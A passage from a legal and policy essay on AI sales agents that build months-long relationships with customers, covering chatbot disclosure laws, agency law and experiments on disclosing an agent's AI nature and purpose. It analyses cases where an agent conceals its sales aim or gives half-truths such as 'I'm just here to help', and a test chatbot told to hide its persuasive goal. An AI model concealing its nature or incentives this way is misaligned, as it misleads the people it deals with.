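So the laws might give Maria one reminder or seventy, and none of them adjusts the number to what she and Sam are discussing.

Washington adds a protection that does not depend on timing. Operators must take reasonable measures to stop a companion chatbot from claiming to be human to any user, including when somebody asks. They must also prevent any output that "refutes or conflicts with" the disclosure. Tobey and colleagues note that several other states have such a ban only for minors. The second requirement could cover more than outright lies, since a text that begins "Just back from lunch!" conflicts with a notice that the writer is a machine.

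### The exception for business bots

As of September 2026, all of these laws except Hawaii's had an exception for chatbots used for business purposes. Hawaii's law therefore covers a firm's agent if it fits the definition. Elsewhere, coverage depends largely on how the exception is worded.

New York's law excludes a system that a business uses "solely for customer service", or strictly to give users information about its products, services and accounts. California's excludes a bot "used only for customer service, a business' operational purposes" and a few other functions. Whether Sam is excluded depends on what "solely" and "only" apply to. The firm would say they apply to its purpose in using Sam, which is to look after customers, and that asking how Maria is coping is good service. Maria's lawyer would argue that they apply to what Sam does, and that a home-security company has no customer-service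 reason to discuss her state of mind for months.

In California, the firm has the stronger argument that Sam is exempt. An early version of the bill, as described by the California Assembly, exempted only bots used for customer service, so an agent that also sells might not have qualified. The final text adds "operational purposes", which could well include sales. California also exempts voice-activated speakers, but only if they do not sustain a relationship or produce outputs likely to elicit emotional responses. The legislature attached no such condition to business bots, so a court would probably infer that it did not want one. If Sam were not exempt, Maria would gain a right to sue and the firm would need a suicide-prevention protocol, but she would get no regular reminders.

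Oregon's exception is even wider. According to *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026), it covers software that operates solely for purposes such as customer service, patient care, financial services or business operations, however well it converses. An agent that books hospital appointments or arranges late loan payments would be exempt there.

Washington's wording brings an agent like Sam back within the law. Its exception for customer-service bots covers only those that do not "sustain a relationship across multiple interactions and generate outputs" likely to stir the user's emotions. This could mean that a bot loses the exemption by doing either thing, or only by doing both. The second reading seems better, because the same section's exception for voice assistants has "or" where this one has "and". Sam loses the exemption on either reading, because it has sustained contact for eight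 months and "How are you coping?" is likely to draw an emotional response from a woman who has just lost her job. If Maria lived in Washington, Sam would probably count as a companion chatbot from 1 January 2027.

Practitioners disagree about how many firms this will cover. Fisher Phillips treats customer-service bots as outside the law because they serve "a narrowly defined, temporally limited purpose". That describes a help window on a website, but not an agent that a firm assigns to one customer for most of a year. *A view from DC as chatbots go mainstream new laws proliferate*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, predicts that ordinary companies will have to comply as their bots become more conversational.

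On the second reading, Sam could remember everything and write to Maria for years and still be exempt, as long as it did not stir her feelings. A firm could try to meet that condition by keeping its agent businesslike, but this would be hard. If Maria writes that she has lost her job, a kind reply may elicit emotion, and ignoring the news would be callous. The statute also does not say that the emotional response must be pleasant, and a debt-collection agent that writes every week about an unpaid bill is likely to cause anxiety.

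These laws may reach the university fundraisers more easily than the general bot statutes do. William & Mary's Wren, for example, keeps up relationships with alumni. The exceptions in New York and Washington fit it poorly, because asking a graduate for a gift may not count as customer service and a university may not count as a "business entity". Wren would still have to ask unprompted emotional questions to count as a companion in New York, but keeping up a relationship would probably be enough in Washington.

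### Colorado's draft rules

Colorado has described the limits of customer service in more detail than any other state. Its Chatbot Safety Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. In August 2026 the Colorado Department of Law proposed rules to explain the Act, the *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026).

One exemption in the Act concerns outputs on "a narrow and discrete topic". The draft explains this as completing a bounded task, such as giving the status of a purchase, answering a billing question or scheduling an appointment. Sam's reminder to change a battery would qualify, but not eight months of conversation that also covers her job and her living alone.

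Another exemption covers services primarily designed and marketed for commercial use by businesses. The department would consider whether any consumer can generally use the interface, whether the seller markets the service mainly to businesses, and whether business functions control its design. These factors conflict for agents like Sam, because a vendor such as Sierra sells to companies, which favours exemption, but consumers read the texts. NetChoice, a technology trade group, asked the department to settle the matter by excluding customer-service functions altogether.

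The draft also lists factors that would suggest a service is "designed to simulate emotional companionship", a phrase that appears in two further exemptions. They include personalised dialogue, the ability to assign the chatbot a name or avatar, simulated empathy, and the ability to recall a user's characteristics, preferences and past conversations. Long-running commercial agents have most of these features. No single factor is decisive. This helps firms, because a name and a customer history are ordinary business tools.

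On timing, the draft comes closest to dealing with long relationships. It requires a notice at the start of the first interaction each calendar day, even in an old thread. It defines a continuous interaction as a sequence of exchanges that "regularly persists regardless of temporary pauses in activity", possibly across several threads or chatbot profiles, so a firm could not reset the three-hour clock by opening a new chat or renaming Sam. Taken literally, though, the definition could make Maria's whole eight months one continuous interaction, with a notice due every three hours, day and night, which the department presumably did not intend. The draft allows a permanently visible label instead of the three-hourly notice, but a firm that sends ordinary texts can't keep a label on Maria's phone screen.

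These provisions may change. The department issued a revised draft on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce that firms needed at least twelve months to comply after the rules were final. The attorney general had offered only to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". Consumer groups including EPIC asked for stronger rules.

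### Do repeated reminders help?

Washington's legislature argued for reminders in the findings that open its act. It found that companion chatbots can sustain long, personalised and "emotionally adaptive" conversations that may influence what users believe, feel and do, and that may blur the line between human and machine for minors. On this view, a single notice at the start is too weak to counter months of messages that read as though a person wrote them. A user may know that the bot is a machine and still stop taking that into account. The findings cite no evidence that reminders reduce the risk they describe.

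The health researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo have argued that mandatory reminders may do nothing for lonely users, or may hurt them. Many people who confide in a chatbot already know it is a machine, so they learn nothing from a reminder. Some confide in it because a machine will not judge them or gossip. Someone with nobody else to talk to may also find it painful to read every few hours that her only listener is not a person.

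Another objection is that people stop reading repeated notices. NetChoice told Colorado that layered, duplicative notices of automated decisions "train consumers to ignore notices altogether". NetChoice has an interest here, because its members would have to send those notices, but its point applies at least as well to a line of text that arrives with every message.

The evidence does not settle the dispute. The donors' continued greetings to a university's AI fundraiser support the researchers' premise that people can know they are dealing with an AI and still feel attached to it, but their replies do not show whether another reminder would upset them, bore them or change what they give. Colorado has in effect deferred the question. The statement of purpose in the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026) describes the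 disclosure rules as leaving room for improvements based on testing whether users remain aware that they are dealing with an AI. Awareness is worth measuring, but a reminder could keep lonely people aware and still make them feel worse.

The argument against reminding lonely users is weaker for a firm's agent than for a companion app. Somebody who downloads a companion app has chosen a machine, whereas Maria bought an alarm and Sam started texting her. She may be mistaken about what Sam is, or may have forgotten what she was told seven months ago, so a reminder could give her information she lacks. She also needs that information to decide whether to confide in Sam and whether to sign. If she has come to rely on Sam for company, a blunt notice may still hurt. That is a reason to word it kindly, but a poor reason for the firm to stay silent, since the firm gains from her attachment.

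### A reminder for a relationship of months

A useful schedule for Maria would follow events in the relationship instead of hours of use. Colorado's draft has the beginnings of this idea. For spoken notices to minors, it would have the department consider whether disclosures come "at meaningful points during the user experience". In an eight-month exchange of texts, those points would include:

- the first message after a long silence, for which Utah's seven days is one possible threshold
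- the moment when the counterpart starts to confide something personal
- any request for money or a signature
- any message in which she asks what the agent is, or writes as if it were human
- a change between the AI and a human employee who writes under the same name

Under such a schedule, Maria might see five or ten reminders, compared with one under the firm's current practice and about 70 under a daily rule. The seven-day threshold would not be enough by itself, because she and Sam text twice a week and never go that long without texting.

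The reminder should be a natural part of the message, in words Maria can act on. In month 3 Sam might write, "I'm sorry about your job. I'm an AI system, so if you'd rather talk to someone here about your account, I can arrange a call." In month 8, the offer could begin, "Before you decide, remember that I'm the company's AI. A member of staff can go through the contract with you." Both messages tell her that Sam is an AI when that matters to her next decision.

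A firm could test this cheaply by randomly assigning customers to receive a single notice, a daily notice or reminders tied to events. After six months, it could ask them whether they think Sam is a person, how they feel about the messages and whether they understood the last offer they accepted.

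## Must the agent say whom it works for and what it is trying to achieve?

Most chatbot statutes require an agent to disclose what it is, but hardly any require it to tell the counterpart whom it works for and what it is trying to get her to do. California's rule on recorded calls comes close, because the caller must give the name of the business and the nature of the call. Otherwise a counterpart depends on older law: agency, misrepresentation, and special rules for a few occupations. In general, a firm may not mislead her about whose interests its agent serves, but it need not disclose the agent's targets.

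### The three kinds of principal

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a summary of American case law that courts often follow, requires an agent to act loyally for the principal's benefit. The agent owes no such loyalty to the third party, but the Restatement sets rules for who must perform the contract with her, depending on what she knew when she made it.

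The Colorado Supreme Court's *Rocky Mountain Exploration, Inc. v. Davis Graham & Stubbs LLP* (2018) sets out the Restatement's three categories, and H2O's *Undisclosed Principal* (2025), a page in an open casebook, matches them to the usual liability. Applied to Sam, they look like this:

| Principal | What the third party knows | Who must usually perform | How Sam might introduce itself |
|---|---|---|---|
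| Disclosed | That the agent acts for someone, and for whom | The principal | "I'm Sam, from your alarm company." |
| Unidentified | That the agent acts for someone, but not for whom | The principal and the agent | "I'm writing for a leading home-security provider." |
| Undisclosed | Neither fact | The principal and the agent | "I'm Sam, and I advise people on home safety." |

*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives a practical reason for the difference. Someone who doesn't know who the principal is cannot check its finances or reputation, so the law lets her hold the agent to the deal. An agent who wants to avoid that liability has a good reason to name the principal.

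Maria knows the company's name, so under these rules the firm is a disclosed principal and owes her whatever the contract promises. Agency law has a category for a hidden principal but none for a hidden aim, so the result would be the same whether the firm scored Sam on renewals, on customer satisfaction or on nothing at all.

### How much an agent may hide

Even hiding the principal is often legal. In the Colorado case, Rocky Mountain Exploration owned a share of some oil and gas leases in North Dakota. It had fallen out with its partner, Tracker, over a buyout offer that it thought too low. Another company, Lario, then bought the share, acting partly for Tracker, and the two buyers agreed to keep Tracker's role secret. Tracker's law firm drafted the contract, stripped identifying metadata from the documents, and hosted both closings on the same day in separate conference rooms. Tracker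 later resold its leases at a large profit, and Rocky Mountain sued.

The court ruled for the law firm. It held that acting for a hidden principal is not fraud in itself, and that the contract's references to Lario's other "investors or partners" had made Tracker an unidentified principal, not an undisclosed one. It added that anyone who wants to know whom an agent works for can ask. Secrecy can be legitimate, for example when a developer needs land from many owners and the last to sell could demand far more than the market price if they knew who was buying. Under the Restatement rule that the parties relied on, a third party can cancel a contract with an undisclosed principal if the agent falsely claimed to act for nobody and the agent or principal had notice that the third party would have refused to deal with the principal.

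Two justices dissented, arguing that a third party has no duty to inquire and that the law firm's conduct could have created a misleading impression even if no single act was a definite false statement.

The majority's reasoning fits Maria's case poorly because it assumes that a hidden principal usually makes no difference to the price or the other terms. A hidden sales target may affect which offer the firm sends her and how hard Sam pushes it. "Simply ask" is also better advice for an oil company with lawyers than for a customer who has no reason to suspect that software has a sales target. Asking would still help her, though, because the answer "No, nobody measures that" would be a false statement of fact.

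### The disclosure problem

Riedl and Desai call the gap in computer science's picture of agents the "disclosure problem". An AI agent built only to serve its user may never tell a third party whom it represents, although she needs to know that to decide whether to do business. In one of their examples, a bot books restaurant tables and resells the reservations. The restaurant might welcome a booking from a regular customer's AI agent and want to refuse the reseller's, but it can't tell them apart, and if nobody turns up it may have no one to charge. They see a particular risk before payment, when an agent can negotiate and make promises without identifying anyone. Most of Maria's relationship with Sam falls in that period, because they text for eight months before any contract is proposed.

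Desai and Riedl's 2026 article is more optimistic. They argue that software can give third parties more reliable information than human agents do. The law encourages human agents to disclose information by threatening liability, but they can still make mistakes or misbehave. Programs usually deal with each other through application programming interfaces (APIs), which accept a request only if it contains specified information in a specified form. An online shop can reject any order that lacks valid credentials and a working card. In one of the article's examples, an AI agent tries to buy a rare book for an absent-minded historian after two pricing algorithms have pushed the price to $24 million. The card company declines the payment and the order fails, so the seller doesn't have to rely on the agent's word that the buyer can pay.

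In most of these examples the third party is a shop dealing with a buyer's agent, which is the reverse of Maria's position. She reads texts on a phone that does not reject messages that lack a stated purpose. She also isn't worried about whether the alarm company can pay its bills.

Part of the argument does carry over. A human salesperson may be motivated by commission, pride and a liking for the customer, and no manager can know exactly how those motives combine. The firm has, however, written down Sam's goal. The software that sends Sam's texts could add a sentence about that goal to every offer, regardless of what the model wrote. This would be more reliable than asking several hundred sales staff to mention their bonuses.

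Desai and Riedl don't claim that the law requires an agent to say whom it works for or what it is trying to achieve. They write that "nothing in agency law requires" even telling a third party that an AI is acting. They want developers to train AI agents to disclose anyway, so that people can judge with whom, or with what, they are dealing.

### If software cannot be an agent

A lawyer could object that agency law does not apply to Sam, because software can't agree to act for anyone. The American Law Institute defines agency as a relationship between two persons, and Kleinberger (2011), in a textbook on the subject, states that a computer program cannot be an agent, even when it serves as an intermediary.

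Desai and Riedl agree, and warn that treating software as a legal agent could help companies disown it. Air Canada tried something similar after its chatbot wrongly told a customer he could get a discount, suggesting to a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected the argument in 2024.

So Maria loses little even if the objection is right. If Sam is only a tool, Sam's texts are the firm's texts, and the firm is responsible for them as it would be for a letter. The rules on misrepresentation still apply, because they do not depend on agency. The firm's employees are still its agents, and a vendor such as Sierra could be one too, because a company counts as a person in law.

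She does lose the pressure that personal liability puts on an agent. A human agent who hides the principal risks having to perform the contract personally, but Sam has no money and nobody can sue it. Kolt (2026) argues more broadly that agency law helps to identify the problems AI agents raise, including unequal information, discretion and loyalty, but that incentives, monitoring and enforcement may not work well on systems that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. Desai and Riedl criticise Kolt's account for concentrating on harm to principals and leaving out third parties. From a third party's point of view, it is fairly clear that any penalty for hiding the agent's purpose has to fall on the firm.

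### What the law requires at arm's length

Maria and the firm deal at arm's length, meaning that each looks after its own interests and owes the other no loyalty. Under the general American rule, a party to such dealings may stay silent but may not mislead. The classic case is *Laidlaw v. Organ* (1817). A merchant in New Orleans learned that the War of 1812 was over and bought a large quantity of tobacco before the news spread and the price jumped. The US Supreme Court held that he had no duty to share what he knew. But it ordered a new trial because a jury should have decided whether he had misled the seller, who had asked him if there was any news.

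Under section 529 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts (1977), a half-truth is a fraudulent misrepresentation if the speaker knows that what it leaves out makes it materially misleading. The Supreme Court distinguished half-truths from pure omissions in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), a securities case, using the example of a child who ate a whole cake. The child tells a half-truth if he tells his parents that he had dessert, but has only omitted something if he says nothing.

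Silence can also create liability. Section 551 of the same Restatement requires a party to correct an earlier statement that was true when made but has since become misleading. This matters more in a relationship of months than in a single sale. If Sam wrote in month 1, "I'm only here to get your alarm working," and the firm gave it a renewal target in month 6, the firm would have to correct the statement before Maria signed. The section also requires a party to disclose facts "basic to the transaction" when it knows that the other side is mistaken about them and would reasonably expect to be told. The renewal score probably doesn't qualify, because it isn't part of what Maria is buying.

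The firm also could not protect itself by keeping Sam ignorant. If the renewal score appeared only on a manager's dashboard, Sam might answer a question about targets with "Not that I know of," and nothing in the model's input would contradict that. But the firm knows about the target and is responsible for Sam's answer, so a court would probably judge the answer by what the firm knew.

Fraud would be hard for Maria to prove, because she would need to show that the firm knew the statement was misleading, that it was material, that she justifiably relied on it and that she lost something as a result. Getting out of the contract is easier, since a material misrepresentation can be enough even if the firm made it innocently. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) does not have to prove intent either. Under its 1983 policy statement on deception, it asks whether a statement or omission is likely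 to mislead consumers acting reasonably, on a point that affects their choices.

### Representatives who must state their side

Some occupations have stricter rules, mostly because people so easily mistake whose side the representative is on.

Rule 4.3 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules, which most states follow in some form, covers a lawyer who deals with someone who has no lawyer. The lawyer may not state or imply that he is disinterested. If he knows, or should know, that the person misunderstands his role, he must make reasonable efforts to correct the misunderstanding. If the person's interests may conflict with his client's, the only legal advice he may give her is to get a lawyer. He can still negotiate with her and explain the terms his client will accept.

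This is the best model for Sam, because the duty arises whenever a misunderstanding appears. If Maria answered the renewal offer by asking "What would you do in my place?", she would plainly be treating Sam as her adviser. Under a rule like 4.3, Sam would have to reply that it works for the company and the company wants her to renew. It could explain the cancellation terms but not tell her signing was wise.

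New York requires an estate agent who represents a home seller to give a prospective buyer a disclosure form at their first substantive contact. The form explains that the agent represents the seller's interests but must still deal honestly with the buyer. A buyer can come to think that a friendly agent who has shown her round four houses is working for her, and the form is meant to prevent that mistake. Sam could make an equivalent disclosure by saying, "I represent the company in this, not you." This would not reveal the renewal score, just as the New York form does not state the agent's commission. It would do Maria little good if Sam said it only in month 1.

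**Endorsers.** The FTC's Endorsement Guides require someone who recommends a product to disclose any connection with the seller that could affect the recommendation's credibility and that the audience would not reasonably expect. A paid influencer, for example, must disclose the payment but not the amount. The guides probably do not cover Sam's offer, because they define an endorsement as a message that consumers are likely to take as the view of someone other than the advertiser. They exclude an announcer whom viewers know only as a drug company's spokesperson, and Sam, which Maria knows as the alarm company's AI, is in a similar position. A text such as "Honestly, I'd go for the three-year plan" comes closer to an endorsement, because it presents the firm's offer as Sam's own opinion.

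The guides' question about what the audience expects is still useful. Maria surely expects an alarm company to want her renewal, but she may not expect Sam, who asked how she was coping, to be scored on renewals. People assume that sales staff earn commission, but an AI has no salary, and some customers may take "I'm an AI" to mean that it has nothing to gain. If Maria does, telling her that Sam is an AI, but not what it is trying to achieve, could leave her more mistaken about its interests than before.

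**Debt collectors.** The strictest of these rules applies to debt collection, a trade that already uses AI agents. The federal Fair Debt Collection Practices Act requires a collector to disclose in its first communication that it is attempting to collect a debt and will use any information it obtains for that purpose. Each later communication must disclose that it comes from a debt collector. The rule would cover a collection agency that used a voice agent like "Eve". A version for Sam might read, "The company uses these messages to encourage you to renew, and it may use what you tell me for that." Maria would have had that warning in month 3, before she wrote that she had lost her job.

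### Is "I'm here to help you" a half-truth?

No rule specific to AI agents or alarm companies clearly makes Sam reveal its renewal score, so Maria's best argument is that something Sam wrote was misleading without it. "I'm here to help you" is the sort of line that such an agent sends constantly. Whether it is a half-truth depends on where it appears:

- At the end of a reminder to change a battery, it is a pleasantry, and true. Maria isn't making a decision that the score could affect.
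- In "I'm here to help you, so I've picked the plan that suits you best," it is worse than a half-truth if the firm's software picked the plan that she was most likely to accept. The second half of the sentence is false.
- Suppose Maria asks, "Do you get anything if I sign?" and Sam replies, "I'm an AI, so I don't earn commission. I'm just here to help you." The remark about commission is accurate. But Maria asked about Sam's interest in the sale, and the reply leads her to think that there is none. This is a half-truth of the dessert kind.

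The bare sentence directly above the renewal offer is the difficult case. The firm would call it puffery, the legal term for vague sales talk that no reasonable person relies on. Every shop assistant offers to help, and customers know that the shop wants their money. Maria would answer that no shop assistant has spent eight months answering her messages and asking how she was coping. After that, she could reasonably take "help you" to mean that Sam is advising her for her own benefit.

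A 2021 settlement gives her argument some support. A subsidiary of TIAA, the retirement-savings company, agreed to pay $97 million after the Securities and Exchange Commission and New York's attorney general accused it of misleading clients. It had trained its advisers to say that their advice was objective and that they put the client first, while giving them incentives to move clients into accounts with higher fees. But "objective" is a much more definite claim than "here to help", and investment advisers have duties that alarm sellers do not.

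So the sentence above the offer is probably not enough on its own for a fraud claim. A regulator would have a better case if it could show that Sam presented itself as Maria's adviser over several months and that customers generally believed it. The firm could avoid the argument by having Sam write, "I'm the company's AI, and it measures me on renewals," though an experiment would be needed to tell whether customers would act differently after reading that.

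## What changes when people are told?

An agent that says "I'm the company's AI, and it measures me on renewals" discloses both its identity and its purpose. Most experiments have tested only the identity disclosure. They suggest that some people won't talk to a caller that identifies itself as a machine, but that a factual argument works about as well with the disclosure as without it on those who do listen. A July 2026 experiment tested both disclosures, and only the purpose disclosure made the chatbot less persuasive.

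### Phone calls to customers and truck drivers

The best-known result is also the worst for firms that disclose. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive a sales call from a chatbot or a human worker. They were customers of a financial services company, and the researchers varied whether and when customers learned that the caller was a bot, according to INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*. Undisclosed bots sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. Disclosure before the conversation cut the purchase rate by more than 79.7%.

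For every 100 sales the bot made when customers weren't told it was a bot, it made about 20 when they were, roughly as many as an inexperienced human. Customers who knew were curt with the bot and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. The effect was smaller when the disclosure came later in the process or when the customer had earlier experience with AI.

This result is now mostly of historical interest. The calls followed a rigid script, and customers in 2019 had good reason to expect little from an AI caller. Customers with more experience of AI reacted less, so the fall would probably be smaller today.

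*Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* (Xu, Dai and Yan, 2026) reports a newer field experiment in which disclosure had a much smaller negative effect. The researchers worked with YunYou Freight, a Chinese platform that matches truck drivers with loads. Its voice chatbot called 11,000 drivers, asked whether they still drove a certain route, and offered them a load. In the control group, the bot introduced itself as "the dispatcher". In other groups, it disclosed that it was an AI, used human-like speech, or did both. The table shows the changes from the control group in percentage points, from the paper's online appendix.

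| What the bot added | Drivers who responded | Drivers interested in the load |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure that it was an AI | −11.1 | +0.8 (not significant) |
| Interjections, such as "well" and "super" | +5.6 | +10.1 |
| Fillers, such as "so, um" | +7.3 | +19.7 |
| Interjections and fillers | +7.3 | +13.3 |
| Interjections, fillers and disclosure | +1.8 (not significant) | +15.0 |

About 85% of drivers in the control group responded, and about 35% showed interest. Disclosure lost the platform many conversations but had no detectable effect on the number of drivers who showed interest. The most likely explanation is that most of the drivers who dropped out would have turned the load down anyway. However, the true effect on interest could be anywhere from a loss of about 2.4 percentage points to a gain of about 4.

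The experiment measured drivers' interest, not completed deliveries, because the bot left the price for someone else to discuss later. Some drivers may also have missed the disclosure, because the Chinese phrase literally means "intelligent customer service" and the bot's next line still called it the dispatcher. Maria's situation also differs from the drivers', because a driver with an empty truck wants a load and she never asked for a three-year contract.

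The last row of the table matters most for candour because it shows that a firm can disclose that its agent is an AI, have it say "um" like a person searching for a word, and lose nothing. The "um" is staging, like the pauses that imitate typing in a text conversation, though it isn't a false statement. With fillers, the share of drivers who gave the bot information about themselves rose by about 11 percentage points. With the full set of human-like features plus disclosure, it rose by 7.5. If texts work the same way, Maria would tell a warm, hesitant Sam more about her life than she would tell a plain one, even after Sam told her it was an AI.

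The platform adopted the human-like speech. Xu and colleagues then compared calls to 572 drivers before and after the change, and found that responses had risen by about 7 points and interest by about 12. The comparison had no control group, so something else may have caused the increases.

### When the chatbot's purpose is disclosed too

For *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) ran an experiment in the last week of July 2026, just before Article 50 of the EU AI Act took effect. They recruited 1,500 British adults, who each rated an assigned policy on a 100-point scale, exchanged two to six rounds of messages with a chatbot, and then rated the policy again.

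The chatbot, which ran on an OpenAI model, argued for the policy on behalf of "a campaign promoting this policy". Its instructions told it to persuade with facts, studies and expert opinion, and not to reveal that persuasion was its goal. They were the same for everyone, and the model had no information about what each participant had read beforehand. Only the disclosure differed:

- The control group saw no disclosure.
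- The label group saw a card stating that they were about to talk to an AI chatbot and not a person. They had to stay on that page for at least ten seconds, and a banner repeated the point throughout the chat.
- The purpose group saw the same card with additions. It named the position the chatbot would argue for, quoted its instructions, and disclosed that it had orders to hide its aim. The banner stated that the chatbot "is instructed to change your opinion".

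Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points in the control group, 13.1 in the label group and 6.3 in the purpose group. After the researchers adjusted for people's starting views, the label made a difference of 0.06 points, and the data rule out an effect of much more than 2 points in either direction. The purpose disclosure reduced the gain in support by 6.8 points compared with the label alone, with a margin of error of about 2.4. The estimated effect was a reduction for all 60 policies.

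People in the purpose group argued back more. About 15.5% wrote something like "I disagree" or "not convinced", against 7.1% of the control group. They rated the chatbot about 5 points colder on a 100-point scale than the control group did and found it more manipulative, but they were not significantly angrier and wrote slightly more messages. They seem to have treated the chatbot as an advocate whose points needed checking, which is reasonable, and some of those points still convinced them.

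The purpose group also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and gave more support to penalties against organisations that use them. Both differences were about a third of a point on 7-point scales. The AI label alone had neither effect.

The experiment doesn't show that a sentence about renewals would halve Sam's influence over Maria. The purpose card combined several facts, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr can't separate their effects. One was that the chatbot had orders to conceal its aim, which would make most people suspicious whatever the aim was. "The company measures me on renewals" is shorter and much less damning. The experiment also measured opinions rather than purchases, used a single model with a strong persuasion prompt, and covered policies on which an earlier study had found people fairly easy to persuade. Participants had to complete two rounds of chat, whereas a customer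 who dislikes a disclosure can stop replying.

The effect of disclosure also depends heavily on what the person already knows. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite research on sponsored posts which suggests that disclosing a persuasive aim adds little when the aim is obvious. When Sam offers Maria a contract, she can see that the company wants her to sign it. She is much less likely to think of renewals in month 3, when Sam asks how she is coping. Disclosure could therefore change more in month 3, by making her think about what to confide, than it would alongside the offer. But the researchers warn that its effect may fade with repetition, and eight months is ample time for that to happen.

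Disclosing an agent's purpose could also weaken persuasion that is good for the person. A healthcare agent trying to get patients to see a specialist might persuade fewer of them if it began by stating that goal. The loss may be small, because most patients would share the goal. But the experiment can't settle this, because it tested campaigns that people had no prior reason to trust.

### When people don't realise that it is an AI

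The label probably failed because people already knew they were talking to an AI. In every group, including the control group, which saw no label, 98% to 99% of participants said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot. Almost 30% of the control group remembered seeing a label. The chatbot wrote polished, fact-filled paragraphs in a survey window, which people in 2026 recognised as the work of an AI.

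So the experiment shows that a label does nothing when it tells people what they already know. It can't show what happens when someone who believes she is dealing with a person learns that she isn't, because hardly anyone in it believed that. Only 2% of the control group were unsure or thought they had talked to a human. Even if the label had wiped out the whole 12.6-point shift among such people, the average would have moved by a quarter of a point, far too little to detect in a sample of 1,500.

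Firms' agents are often harder to recognise as AI. The Australian radio host who talked to "Daniel" for several minutes did not know Daniel was an AI, and a two-line text about a battery gives a reader almost no clues. A plain "I'm an AI" tells people in that position something they didn't know.

Two other experiments come closer to this case because they varied what people believed about the source. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed about 1,600 Americans an AI-written message about a policy that few people had strong views on, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing. The message was about equally persuasive in all three groups. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also cite work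 by Boissin and colleagues on live conversations, which found that people who thought they were talking to a human shifted their views about as much as people who knew they were talking to an AI.

These results make sense for arguments that rest on facts, since a statistic is no better or worse for coming from a machine. They are less reassuring about Maria, who might sign partly because she likes Sam, or feels that somebody at the company knows her situation and wouldn't steer her wrong. The experiments did not test reasons like these, which depend on what Sam is.

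The truck-driver results also conflict with the phone-call results, and the evidence doesn't resolve the conflict. The truck-driver results fit the idea that disclosure mainly affects whether people engage at all. But Luo and colleagues found that their phone-call result held up after they allowed for non-response and hang-ups, so disclosure must also have reduced sales among customers who stayed on the line. The results may differ because of the year, the quality of the bots, or the gap between agreeing with an argument and spending money. The last possibility is the most worrying for a firm deciding what Sam should say, because Sam's job is to sell.

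### Being found out

*The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports thirteen experiments on people and organisations that used AI in their work. Those who disclosed it were consistently trusted less than those who did not. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) puts the total number of participants at more than 5,000. It reports that disclosure lowered students' trust in a professor who used AI for grading by 16%, investors' trust in firms that used AI in their advertisements by 18%, and clients' trust in graphic designers by 20%. Softer wording, such as adding that a human had reviewed the output, did not remove the loss of trust. The loss was smaller among people with a favourable attitude to technology, but it was still present. A firm that keeps quiet also has to consider what happens if people find out some other way.

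Trust fell further when a third party revealed the use of AI than when the user admitted it. Schilke told Ober that such exposure was "the worst possible outcome as far as trust is concerned".

These findings do not transfer directly to Sam. A professor who has a machine do her grading is still the professor, and students trust her less for skipping work they expected her to do. A follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (Schilke and Reimann, 2026), traced the loss of trust to three impressions: that the person's way of working is unusual, that she is less committed to the job, and that the result is less authentically hers. Nobody can accuse Sam of laziness, but Maria could feel that the company couldn't be bothered to give her a person. She might plausibly feel this when Sam replies to the news about her job, where she might have expected human attention, but is unlikely to when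 it reminds her about a battery. The loss of trust should therefore carry over to some of Sam's messages and not to others.

The penalty for exposure carries over more easily. It depends on concealment, and a company can conceal something as well as a professor can.

In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Long, Oyewole and colleagues showed 1,500 American adults four health messages from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency. Some participants saw a label disclosing that AI had generated or edited the messages. Others saw no label, and learned after reading all four that, according to news reports, the CDC had been using AI for such messages and had decided not to disclose it. Participants who learned this afterwards rated the CDC half a point less trustworthy, on a 7-point scale, than those who saw the label. As far as the researchers knew, no AI had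 actually written any of the messages, so their quality can't explain the difference.

Early disclosure had drawbacks too. It lowered the credibility of the messages by about 0.2 points, and people learned less from them. Long and colleagues describe this as 17% less information, but the figure comes from a model of the odds of answering a question correctly. Participants got about 79% of the questions right, so the loss is about three percentage points. Even a loss that small would matter to Maria if an AI label made her read the cancellation terms less carefully.

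A second experiment found a similar pattern, with less of a downside to disclosure. Long (2025), in *Perceptions of AI-generated news*, tested 997 people and found that an AI byline at the top of a news story did not significantly reduce the story's credibility, but revealing hidden AI use later did. These results are preliminary.

In the 2019 sales calls, late disclosure meant that the bot identified itself later in the process, and it did better than a bot that did so at the start. In the CDC experiment, the news came from outside the agency and included the fact that the agency had chosen to hide it. A firm that discloses late can't count on people reacting as they did in the sales calls. If Sam had never mentioned automation and then announced in month 8 that it was an AI, Maria could fairly ask why it had waited, and she might react more as if a secret had been exposed than as if Sam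 had introduced itself late.

### What the firm gains by keeping quiet

On a single call, the firm has a fairly plain incentive not to tell the customer that she is talking to an AI. Disclosure led to an immediate loss of most of the sales in the 2019 experiment and a tenth of the conversations in the freight experiment. The customer has only a few minutes to find out, and the firm may never speak to her again afterwards. *Chatbots can help improve sales…provided you don’t reveal it’s a chatbot*, from Temple University's Fox School, puts the commercial advice in its title, although Luo adds in the article that sales also suffer if the customer "realizes it's just a robot on the line".

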